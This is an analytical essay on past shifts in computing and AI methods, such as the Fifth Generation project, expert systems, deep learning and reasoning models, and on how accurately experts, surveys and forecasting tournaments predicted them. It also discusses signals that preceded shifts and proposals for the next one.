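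In logic programming, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer searches for a proof of the answer. For example, it can work out that Anna is Clara's grandparent from the facts that Anna is Ben's parent and Ben is Clara's parent, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A difficult question may have many possible lines of proof, and different processors can try them at the same time. A computer with hundreds of processors therefore seemed well suited to logic programming.

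Japan's plan alarmed other countries. Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck published a book in 1983 warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing, and Feigenbaum called for a national programme on the scale of the space shuttle. He had co-founded companies that sold expert systems, so he stood to gain from such a programme. American firms formed a research consortium. DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative, and Britain and the European Community started their own programmes, all before it was clear whether the Japanese approach worked.

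*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the project's cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff at around 100 young engineers. By the project's end in 1992, they had produced five models of parallel computer. One of them had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

Technical reviewers judged the project more favourably than the press did. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised it for showing that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and for its large gains from parallelism. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers considered the vision a great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure. Tick valued the people the project had trained. Watkins, summarising a New York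 Times report of June 1992, mentions hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers, many more than ICOT employed at any one time. Bibel and Tick both knew ICOT's researchers well, and Tick had worked there, so they may have been generous.

ICOT had started from a high-level language and built hardware to suit it, while its competitors started from ordinary processors and slowly added parallelism. Tick also thought the two approaches would meet, and asked who would then be in the better position. The competitors turned out to be better placed. Most programmers still use languages that give the computer step-by-step instructions, and parallel computing spread through conventional processors and graphics chips. The Fifth Generation's planners correctly predicted that computers would become massively parallel and that people would talk to them in ordinary language, but they were wrong to expect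 logic programming to make this possible.

### The end of the von Neumann architecture, and of silicon

In an undated article for Communications of the ACM, apparently from about 2017, the journalist R. Colin Johnson predicted that the von Neumann architecture would begin to lose its dominance by 2020. He expected learning computers with a mixture of designs to have replaced it by 2045, its hundredth anniversary. His reason was the bottleneck between memory and processor. An ordinary computer has to fetch the instruction and the numbers, then store the result, even to add 2 and 2. The brain calculates and stores in the same place, and uses about 20 watts.

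Johnson's main example was IBM's TrueNorth, a chip modelled on networks of brain cells. IBM had expanded its systems from 256 artificial neurons to 64 million in six years, about an eightfold increase every year, but few people outside research laboratories ever used them. Most AI calculations moved from ordinary processors to other chips, as an analyst quoted in the article expected, but these were mainly graphics chips, which still fetch instructions and data from memory. The forecast for 2020 was right about mixed hardware but wrong about brain-like chips, and it is too early to judge the forecast for 2045.

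Gallium arsenide was expected to replace silicon. Electrons move through it several times faster, and in the 1980s Seymour Cray, the best-known supercomputer designer, chose it for his Cray-3. But the material was brittle, expensive and hard to make into dense chips, while silicon kept improving. Cray's company delivered only one Cray-3, to a research centre in Colorado, and went bankrupt in 1995. Gallium arsenide later became common in the radio circuits of mobile phones.

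| Forecast shift | Expected by | What was wrong | What was right in another form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems throughout business | About 1990 | Reach, ease of upkeep | Business logic, network security |
| Lisp machines | 1980s | Special processors | Windows, mouse, hypertext |
| Fifth Generation | 1992 | Logic programming | Massive parallelism |
| Brain-like chips | Beginning by 2020 | The replacement | Other chips for AI work |
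| Gallium arsenide computers | 1990s | Displacing silicon | Phone radios |

In every row, the forecasters correctly expected the technology to be useful but wrongly expected it to displace the standard method. If the forecasts were graded only on whether the technology was possible, all five would pass. These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because they are well-known examples and nobody has compiled a full list of the shifts that qualified people expected.

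### Early dates for human-level AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are easier to collect, because many people have made them and most gave dates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traced several by the mathematician I. J. Good to their original texts. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, so it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he wrote that the next step was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. With more money, people could then build one as capable as a human baby and educate it, and it would go on to design better machines. He guessed 1978 for all of this. By 1970 his guess had moved to about 1994, give or take ten years, so the wait he expected had grown from 16 years to 24.

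Good's colleagues were less confident. In a 1972 survey, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when machines would have adult human intelligence. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. No such machine existed by 2022, so nearly six in ten were too optimistic. The largest group was right, although the survey did not measure how confident respondents were.

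Later writers have often made the early optimism look worse than it was. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do", but in the same passage he said people would keep many jobs in which they had a comparative advantage, including work on rough ground and dealing with other people face to face. Minsky denied a quotation attributed to him in a 1970 magazine article, which also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Muehlhauser still concludes that AI hype peaked from 1956 to 1973. He found that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about narrow expert systems, and a search for dated individual forecasts of human-level AI turned up only three between 1971 and 1992.

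That search produced 65 forecasts. About 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew one another in the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. The forecasts are therefore far from independent, and they provide less evidence than 65 independent forecasts would.

The sceptics of the period are more informative about methods. Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely correct in 1965 about why the techniques of the day would fail, and that AI researchers hardly answered him. Claude Shannon went further in 1961, suggesting that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which components worked in groups and none had a simple function by itself. Neural networks work in roughly this way. In 1963 he called simulated nerve nets important in the long run but expected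 nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two, barring a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He was right about the direction 51 years before AlexNet, though he gave no date for success.

### Studies of technology forecasts

Several researchers have scored large sets of technology forecasts. In 2002 Richard Albright published a study of a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged that fewer than half had happened in time, but that about 80% of those in computers and communications had. Albright attributed this higher rate to the steady trends behind those forecasts, such as the falling cost of computing.

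That is encouraging for people who forecast what cheaper computers will do. It is weak evidence that people can forecast new methods, because someone can foresee electronic banking without knowing how anyone will program the bank's computers.

In 2013, Shannon Fye, Carie Mullins and two colleagues compared forecasts from many sources, following an analysis Mullins published in 2012. Only two of the nine attributes they examined, the forecasting method and how far ahead the forecast was made, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best for predicting when. The forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. In 2018 Mullins separately studied long-term forecasts, which had the problems already described for old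 forecasts.

Also in 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti scored forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Their assessors rated the forecasts as quite accurate overall, even 20 to 30 years ahead. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about physical effects, such as new weapons. This agrees with Albright's result for computers and a similar finding by Fye and colleagues. But military planners also fund the things they forecast, which makes some of these predictions partly self-fulfilling.

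A quantitative method produced an accurate forecast for chess. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes how the textbook writers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. In 1995 they correctly predicted that a program would pass Kasparov's level in 1997. Simon had missed by thirty years, but Russell and Norvig had a far easier task, because they had three decades of data, were forecasting only two years ahead, and the method did not change in that time.

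A shift to a new method usually has no such trend line to extend. The accuracy studies are also limited because they all count how many published forecasts came true, not how much of what happened was forecast, so Kahn and Wiener could have been right about all hundred innovations and still have missed every shift to a new method.

### What AI researchers expected

Since 2016 there have been four large surveys of researchers who publish at the main machine learning conferences. In the first two, respondents predicted dates for specific milestones as well as for human-level AI, and Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) scored some of the answers in *Forecasting AI Progress*.

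By the start of 2022, AI had reached two milestones, both earlier than researchers had forecast in 2016. They gave AI an even chance of beating human players at a set of Atari video games by late 2033, and it did so in March 2020. They expected it to beat top poker players by mid-2021, and it did so in July 2019. In late 2019, less than six months before DeepMind announced the Atari result, a new group forecast it for 2024.

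These two milestones make the forecasts look too late, because by 2022 a milestone forecast for 2033 could count as a miss only if it came early. A fairer test adds up the probabilities for all the milestones. By that measure, the 2016 group expected 3.92 to be met by January 2022, and two were. The 2019 group expected 1.65, and one was. The researchers therefore expected slightly too much progress, though neither difference was statistically significant. The 2016 group was also asked when milestones would be feasible, and some may have been feasible but unmet because nobody attempted them. The milestone that group thought closest, beating the best people at Angry Birds, was still unmet.

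At least one later advance came sooner than forecast. The average forecast in the 2016 survey of researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050. In November 2025, about 25 years before that date, DeepSeek reported a system that scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's problems, on which the best human had scored 90.

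| Survey | Even chance of human-level AI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 |
| 2019 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2047 |

The definitions vary a little, and Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 figure to match their own method. They also resurveyed 49 people who had answered in 2016. That group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076, although so small a sample could have shifted by chance. In the same survey, the forecast dates for 13 of 18 milestones moved earlier, including the date for a bestselling novel written by AI, which went from 2059 to 2034. Researchers were apparently becoming more optimistic about particular tasks without changing their overall forecast.

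The forecast date barely changed for six years, then moved 13 years between the 2022 survey, which came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey, which came after it. Nobody can yet score the forecasts, but such a large revision shows that the year's progress surprised researchers.

The dates also depend heavily on the question. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that changing the wording can move an answer by ten to fifteen years. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 as the date for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The time needed for adoption may explain some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it. Such surveys are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of the year a shift will arrive.

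### Benchmark forecasts and a tournament

Questions about benchmarks are easier to score, because they resolve within a few years and leave little room for interpretation. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, paid experienced forecasters to predict the best scores on four tests. Two were for language models: MATH, which consists of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Of the other two, one tested recognition of actions in videos, and the other tested recognition of pictures altered slightly to fool the system.

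| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasters made their prediction. They expected just over 50% by 2025, which Steinhardt, who had helped create the test, found surprisingly fast. Google reached that level in less than a year by training a large language model further on mathematical text, letting it write out its working and taking the most common of many answers. The forecasters had extrapolated from progress with an older way of using models. They were too optimistic about altered pictures, where there was no comparable change of method.

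The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, with 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term political and economic questions, and most of the others were experts on particular risks. In 2025 the institute scored the questions that had resolved. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

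| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred on all four questions, and the superforecasters were further off. But all four questions depended on how well language models would learn to reason, so the errors are closer to one mistake than to four. Across all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, neither group was clearly more accurate. Skill at ordinary forecasting evidently did not help people foresee this change, and expertise helped only a little.

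### Do forecasters now expect too little?

From about 2021 to 2023, most of the scored errors in forecasting AI's progress in language and mathematics were underestimates. Christiano and Yudkowsky's odds on the Olympiad are one example. The writer Benjamin Todd has pointed out a smaller one, in which researchers in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027, and a year later had moved the date to 2025.

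Forecasts made since then have erred in both directions. AI Digest, a site that explains AI trends, asked several hundred people for predictions about 2025. Their forecasts were fairly close on benchmarks but far too low on AI companies' revenue. Early in 2026, the team behind AI 2027, which includes Kokotajlo, graded its own scenario for the previous year. On the measures the team could quantify, progress had run at about two-thirds of the predicted pace. This error shows that predicting faster progress in every forecast would be a poor correction, but not that the typical forecaster had become too optimistic, because the team had expected faster progress than most people.

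The timing of the errors suggests that forecasters are reasonably accurate while a method lasts but predict much too little progress when a better one is about to arrive. This seems a better explanation than general pessimism. Steinhardt's forecasters and the tournament's participants made their predictions just before language models began to reason well, and they extrapolated from models that could not. Coulom had made the same mistake about Go in 2014. People who forecast 2025 already knew about o1, and their errors on benchmarks were much smaller. However, only a few groups of questions support this explanation, and most of them concern the same kind of model. Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

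## Signals that came before the shifts

Forecasters tend to underestimate progress just before a better method arrives, so it would help to know what signs come first. The table shows how far ahead anyone foresaw each shift. Its last three columns give, for each group, the longest lead time of any text that got the direction or most of the mechanism right. "12 / 41" means 12 years before the first demonstration and 41 years before adoption began.

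| Shift | Earliest correct direction | Earliest correct mechanism | First demonstration | Adoption | Outsiders | Builders | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored program | Hartree, 1949 | Von Neumann, 1945 | 1948 | Mid-1950s | None / 6 | 3 / 10 | None |
| Machine learning | Turing, 1947 | Samuel, 1959 | 1959 | 1988 to about 2005 | None found | 12 / 41 | None |
| Deep learning | Shannon, 1961 | LeCun, 1998 | 2012 | 2013 to 2016 | 51 / 52 | 14 / 15 | None |
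| Pretraining | LeCun, 2016 | Dai and Le, 2015 | 2018 | 2019 to 2021 | None / 0 | 3 / 4 | None |
| Reasoning models | Kokotajlo, 2021 | Zelikman and colleagues, 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 3 / 4 | 2 / 3 | Unclear |

Some entries in the table rely on a loose definition of a forecast. Turing argued in 1947 for machines that learn, but Samuel was the first to write that they would make much programming unnecessary. If we counted only outright forecasts, the builders' lead for machine learning would fall to 29 years before adoption and none before the demonstration. Shannon has the longest lead in the table, but he gave neither a mechanism nor a date, so nobody could have acted on his forecast. For the stored program and for pretraining, someone worked out the mechanism before anyone forecast that the field would adopt it.

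### Six signals

Someone at the time could have looked for six signals before most of the field began to move. The next table shows how many of the five shifts each signal preceded and how many of five false alarms also had it. The false alarms are expert systems, Lisp machines, the Fifth Generation, brain-like chips and gallium arsenide.

| Signal | Shifts, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
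| A measured bottleneck in the old method | 5 | 3 |
| A small working demonstration | 5 | 5 |
| A steep fall in the cost of a needed input | 5 | 2 |
| An advantage that grows with scale | 4 | 0 |
| Researchers changing sides | 1 | 3 |
| Expert consensus | 0 | 1 |

The counts are rough. Several depend on judgement, the false alarms are well-known cases rather than a random sample, and there are so few cases that a difference of one or two means little.

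### Bottlenecks, demonstrations and cheaper inputs

A bottleneck shows that the old method is in trouble, but not what will replace it. DEC could not write an ordinary program to configure its computers, Lisp ran slowly on standard chips, and ordinary processors spend much of their time waiting for memory. None of these problems led to a new standard method.

A bottleneck is more likely to signal a shift if progress makes it worse. Faster electronics made a tape reader more of an obstacle, and the more ambitious a program was, the less feasible it was for Turing's sixty programmers to write it. Lisp, by contrast, ran slower on ordinary chips by a roughly fixed factor, so a few years of ordinary progress made up the difference. This test can still fail. The gap between processor and memory speeds widened for decades, but chip designers eased the problem with faster memory and parallel processing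 instead of adopting brain-like chips.

All ten cases had a small working demonstration, so a demonstration alone cannot distinguish shifts from false alarms. In 1986 XCON was already saving DEC money, while neural networks had no comparable success. The demonstrations that preceded real shifts tended to carry over to new problems with less work. Hinton's group trained networks on graphics chips to recognise speech, and much the same approach then worked on photographs. XCON's rules could configure only DEC's computers, so every other company had to write its own.

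Falling costs are also an ambiguous signal, because cheaper computers help old methods as well as new ones. Symbolics cut its prices steeply and still lost to ordinary workstations. A fall in cost is a clearer signal when only the new method can make much use of what has become cheap. For example, another 100 million words of text would have improved Jelinek's word counts but done nothing for a hand-written grammar.

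### An advantage that grows with scale

Suppose a hand-crafted method has an error rate of 0.5 × C^−0.05, where C is compute, and a general learner has an error rate of 2 × C^−0.15. The numbers are invented, but the formulas have the same form as the scaling laws for language models.

| Compute | Hand-crafted method's error | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
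| 1 million | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 billion | 0.18 | 0.09 |

At 1,000 units of compute, the learner's error is twice that of the hand-crafted method. But ten times the compute cuts the learner's error by 29%, and the hand-crafted method's by only 11%. The two errors are equal when C^0.1 = 4, where C is the compute used, so C is 4^10, or about 1.05 million units. If the compute that researchers can afford doubles every 18 months, it grows tenfold in about five years. Someone who measured both methods at 1,000 and 10,000 units could therefore have predicted the crossing about ten years ahead from their rates of improvement, while the learner was still behind.

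As far as the record shows, this is also the only signal that none of the five false alarms had. The Lisp machines' lead over ordinary chips shrank over time. The Fifth Generation's computers ran faster with more processors, but so did other computers. Machine learning was the only shift that lacked the signal, because nobody is known to have compared, before the 1987 speech contest, how rules and statistics improved with scale.

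### What can make a slope mislead

Small measurement errors cause large errors in the predicted date. Suppose the researcher in the example measures the learner's error at 10,000 units as 0.53 instead of 0.50, which is 5% too high. A line through the two points then puts the crossing at about 7 million units, four years late. A 10% error puts it at about 140 million units, more than ten years late.

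Real measurements can easily be off by that much. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 4 million to 268 million weights under many combinations of settings, such as how much each training step changes the weights. They could not see a scaling law when they tried 4 combinations at each size, but it was clear with 64 and accurate with 256.

Small models are also harder to tune. About 8% of random settings came close to the best result for the smallest model, compared with 28% for one with 134 million weights. A researcher who tries only a few settings will therefore tend to underestimate how well small models can perform, which makes the slope look too steep.

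Extending even a well-measured curve far is risky, because its floor, the loss that no amount of compute would remove, is hard to estimate from small models. Lourie and colleagues illustrate this with normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range. A transformer can have them before or after each main step, and researchers took nearly three years to settle on "before". The small experiments led to the same answer. But the extrapolation eventually put "after" ahead if each design's curve had its own floor, though not if both curves shared one. They relied on the comparison near their data, where "before" scaled better.

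Rankings can reverse with a small increase in model size. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million weights did better after 36 passes through a small set of Wikipedia-derived text than after 24, but models with 80 million weights did better after 24.

A forecaster who varies only the size of the model can miss the effect of training length. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026), which covers the rules that programs use to update a network's weights, reports that the advantage of one family of rules shrinks as models grow, and that the ranking also changes with the amount of training text.

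### Do new algorithms help more at larger scale?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given performance in language modelling by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the sources of this gain. They reversed recent improvements in small transformers, but the ones they tested explained less than a tenfold gain.

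They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extended the curves to 2023 levels of compute, all the changes they considered gave a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, and the better balance of model size and data that Hoffmann's group recommended contributed another 3.7. Together, these two changes gave a gain of about 1,300-fold, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

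If this is right, two changes produced most of the progress, and much of their value didn't show up in small experiments. But Epoch AI points out in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the conclusions extrapolate to 10^23 operations from LSTM runs that used fewer than 10^17. The models had at most 29 million weights, which is in the range where Lourie and colleagues found tuning most difficult. Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings could improve the LSTM's slope.

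Better data may instead explain part of the gain, since Patel and Han found that better data had improved training more than better models had. Epoch AI thinks data and scale both matter, but is not sure that either accounts for the numbers.

A useful method can look harmful at first. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small language models at two sizes with and without several innovations. The innovations they expected to need a lot of compute worsened the smaller models and made little difference to the larger ones. That fits the crossing-curves pattern, though they tested only two sizes and saw no clear improvement at the larger one. They also count the transformer among the innovations that need a lot of compute. But in tests by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was already well ahead of the LSTM at small scale, so its performance there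 would have shown that it was better, though not how much better it would be at larger scale.

Laboratories without large budgets can also invent new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 innovations used in two leading open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. The inventors of the transformer trained their models on one machine with eight graphics chips. But Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced each idea, and later full-scale tests of how well the ideas worked often took far more compute.

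### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, turned the scale signal into a general rule. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that general methods win in the end if they can use more computation, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers prefer to build in what they know about a problem, since this helps within the length of a typical project. Progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning overtakes theirs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. (He places the speech contest in the 1970s, more than ten years before the ones that Koch and Peterson describe.)

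The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had designed convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. People also choose the network and label the training data, so human ingenuity has moved rather than disappeared. He wanted to count the total cost of a method, including the electricity. He also reported that some chip designers saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip stretching from one year towards twenty.

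*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) adds that using more compute is often impractical, and offers Stockfish, the leading chess program, as a counterexample to the bitter lesson. Stockfish is only a partial counterexample, because since 2020 it has used a small neural network to judge positions.

Brooks was right about where the ingenuity goes, but Sutton can also be right about which methods win. Sutton's essay came out a year before GPT-3 and five years before o1, and it was right about the direction of both. But a forecaster using his rule would also have favoured the Fifth Generation, because its computers used hundreds of processors to search for proofs, and search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. All four of his examples are successes, and Gwern's account of starved methods has the same gap. The rule helps to tell general methods from hand-built ones, but a forecaster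 still needs measured slopes to tell a good general method from a bad one.

### Jumps and crossings

A change of method does not always produce a jump in results. The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the temperature of superconductors. Grace (2020) reports in *Discontinuous progress in history* that ten events each brought more than a century of progress at the previous rate. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, but the group chose trends where it suspected jumps, so the usual share is probably lower.

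AlexNet was not among the ten. It was only a few years ahead of the trend in its contest, and that trend was based on just two earlier contests. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. Someone who waits for a result a century ahead of the trend before believing in a new method may therefore never see one.

The record for crossing the Atlantic is a better model for these shifts, because it jumped even though planes gained speed and range gradually. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. By 1919, when a plane could fly the necessary 1,600 miles without stopping, it was about four times as fast as a liner.

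Grace writes that anyone following the speeds of planes and rockets could have predicted a similar jump when the first intercontinental missile flew in 1957. In computing, this means tracking a new method's own progress while it still performs worse than the old one, as Moravec did with programs that read print.

The rate of progress changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, as happened in image recognition after 2012.

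### Researchers changing sides

Researchers mostly switched methods too late to give any warning of a shift. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) tracked keywords at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2000 to 2018. Terms such as "convolutional neural network" hardly appeared before 2012 and spread quickly afterwards, while mentions of support vector machines declined. Vision researchers were also late to take up language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) shows work on language models rising almost vertically at their main conference only from 2023, about two years after most language researchers had adopted pretraining.

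The most prominent researchers are a poor early signal of a shift. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or a similar conference in the ten years before deep learning took off, and measured how closely each person's new papers resembled their old ones. Researchers who were already successful, or who worked in established teams, changed their research more slowly.

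Before the shift, researchers who stayed with familiar topics were cited about as much as those who moved to new ones. Afterwards, a ten-point increase in similarity to their earlier work was associated with a citation rank about two percentiles lower, although the researchers who changed least published more papers. The study cannot prove that staying put caused the lower rank, but it suggests that incumbents did not hurry to change because their old work still produced publications.

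A rush of people into a field has also been a misleading signal. *Deep Learning in Science* finds two booms in citations to neural network research. The earlier one drew on work such as John Hopfield's 1982 paper on networks modelled on physical systems. Someone who joined it in the late 1980s chose the right method more than twenty years too early. Expert systems, Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation also drew many people. The stored program is the one clear case where a rush was good advance evidence, because several groups in Britain and the United States were building machines like the EDVAC before any such machine ran.

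Expert consensus was an even less reliable signal. No majority of experts is known to have expected any of the five shifts before its first demonstration, though insiders may have expected reasoning models. The new method that experts most clearly agreed to support was expert systems in business. At various times, they also agreed that statistical speech recognition and neural networks were dead ends. Expert doubt alone is therefore not enough reason to give up on a method, but it isn't evidence in the method's favour either, since experts are usually right when they ignore a method.

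### Knowing what but not when

Even a signal that points to the right shift leaves its date uncertain. In *Predicting too early is as bad as not predicting at all*, the designer Don Norman describes coming across a wireless sensor for house plants that he had predicted 16 years earlier. When Apple released one of the first digital cameras in the early 1990s, he was also convinced that it was the future. The camera failed, and Apple withdrew it. Norman was right about digital photography, but a company that acted on his forecast at the time would have lost money.

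One reason is that a shift usually needs several things at once, and the last of them to arrive sets the date. Suppose a method needs three inputs, such as data, chips and a training technique, and each is equally likely to be ready in 5 years or in 15. The average wait for any one of them is 10 years. But all three will be ready in 5 years only one time in eight, so the average wait for the whole set is

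(1/8 × 5) + (7/8 × 15) = 13.75 years

A forecaster who studies only one input will tend to expect the shift too early. Fye and Mullins found technology forecasts as likely to be late as early, so other errors must often lead forecasters to expect a shift too late. One is overlooking an input that is already available, as most vision researchers did with graphics chips after 2009.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans suggests looking for a path of useful steps from an early product to a better one. In *Not even wrong*, he notes that the first Apple computer and the iPhone both looked like toys, but each had an obvious route to something better. Apple's Newton, a pocket computer of the 1990s, and the first wave of virtual reality had no such route. Anyone could have predicted that falling chip prices would make them practical one day, but it made sense to ignore them for twenty years.

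Neural networks read checks in the 1990s, but for the next decade few buyers wanted larger ones. Video games, by contrast, created sustained demand for better graphics chips. A forecaster in 2000 could have predicted the price of those chips fairly well from the video game market, but not when someone would decide to train a large network on them.

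## How to judge what is proposed as the next shift

In late 2026 the leading AI developers mostly follow one recipe. They pretrain a large transformer on material that people produced, train it further in several stages, and freeze its weights before release. The released model can still search documents, use tools and reason at length. The later stages of training have begun to match or overtake pretraining in compute, according to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Anyone who forecasts the next shift should say which part of this recipe developers will give up.

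Some forecasts can't be scored because they give no date and no test. One example is the "next computing paradigm" that HiPEAC, a European network of more than 2,000 computing experts, described in Communications of the ACM in 2024. It would merge the web, the cloud, connected devices and AI into one "coherent, federated ecosystem".

Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, distinguish true paradigm shifts from "evolutions" of the present method. They call a change an evolution if a large community is already working on it, and they consider true shifts "near impossible" to predict. This is partly because their definition excludes most changes that anyone could see coming. Reasoning models would probably count as an evolution. The candidates below include both kinds.

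### The case for keeping the present method

The simplest forecast is that developers will give up nothing, because larger models, more data and longer reasoning will be enough. Genewein and colleagues do not commit themselves to this view, but they set out the growth rates behind it. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware 2.5-fold and the efficiency of algorithms threefold:

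1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. Under the 2020 scaling law, a thousand times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.15, or 0.71. Many people who dismissed such modest-looking gains before GPT-3 were wrong about what they would bring.

Spending is the hardest of these trends to sustain. At 2.5-fold a year, it would rise almost 10,000-fold in a decade. If spending stayed flat, the other two trends would still multiply effective compute by about 3 million over that decade, provided algorithms kept improving at the same rate without bigger experiments. Developers may also run out of high-quality text later this decade, by one estimate, though they can replace some of it with material that models generate and programs check.

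Supporters also argue that once a model can do the work of one skilled person, a company can run millions of copies of it at high speed. Together the copies might achieve far more than any person could, even if the model never improved further.

The main objection to the recipe is that it will not reach human-level AI without additions such as continual learning (learning that continues after release). Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus on this. But developers may be able to add such additions to a pretrained transformer, as they did with reinforcement learning.

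A checkable version of the forecast is that at the end of 2031 the five most capable public systems will still start from a transformer pretrained mainly on human material. A rival that matched them without such pretraining, and improved faster with compute, would refute it. Genewein and colleagues also describe a thought experiment about whether the recipe has a limit. They doubt that a model trained only on writing from before Newton could work out general relativity. Far too little of that writing exists to run the experiment, but a developer could train a model only on text written up to the year 2000 and ask it to work out later discoveries.

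### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Rich Sutton expect developers to stop relying mainly on human data. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes agents that learn for months or years from the results of their own actions. The rewards would also come from results. For example, the reward for a cake recipe would depend on how the cake tasted to someone who ate it, rather than on an expert's guess from reading the recipe. A health agent could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep.

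Silver and Sutton argue that human data is running out and that imitation cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs, generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning, and in 2024 became the first program to reach medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton call the transition "imminent" but do not name a year.

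On one reading, they have already been proved right. They graph the history of AI as the share of the field's effort and computation that goes into reinforcement learning, and that share has risen sharply since they wrote. But they also expect agents to keep learning for as long as they operate, which the released models do not do.

Their definition of learning is broad enough to include an agent that adapts only through the text it reads. *Forage V2* (2026) describes agents that write down lessons from finished jobs in documents that people and other models can read. This may be very useful, but it doesn't require developers to change how they train models. The shift has probably begun if such notes count as learning, but it hasn't if the weights have to change.

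Sutton wants a model's weights to keep changing as it learns. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left John Carmack's company Keen in July. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed set a target of a trillion-weight network that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. At 16 bits each, the weights alone would take up 2 terabytes. Sutton and Javed also call synthetic data "a big mistake", arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator, though many developers are relying on it.

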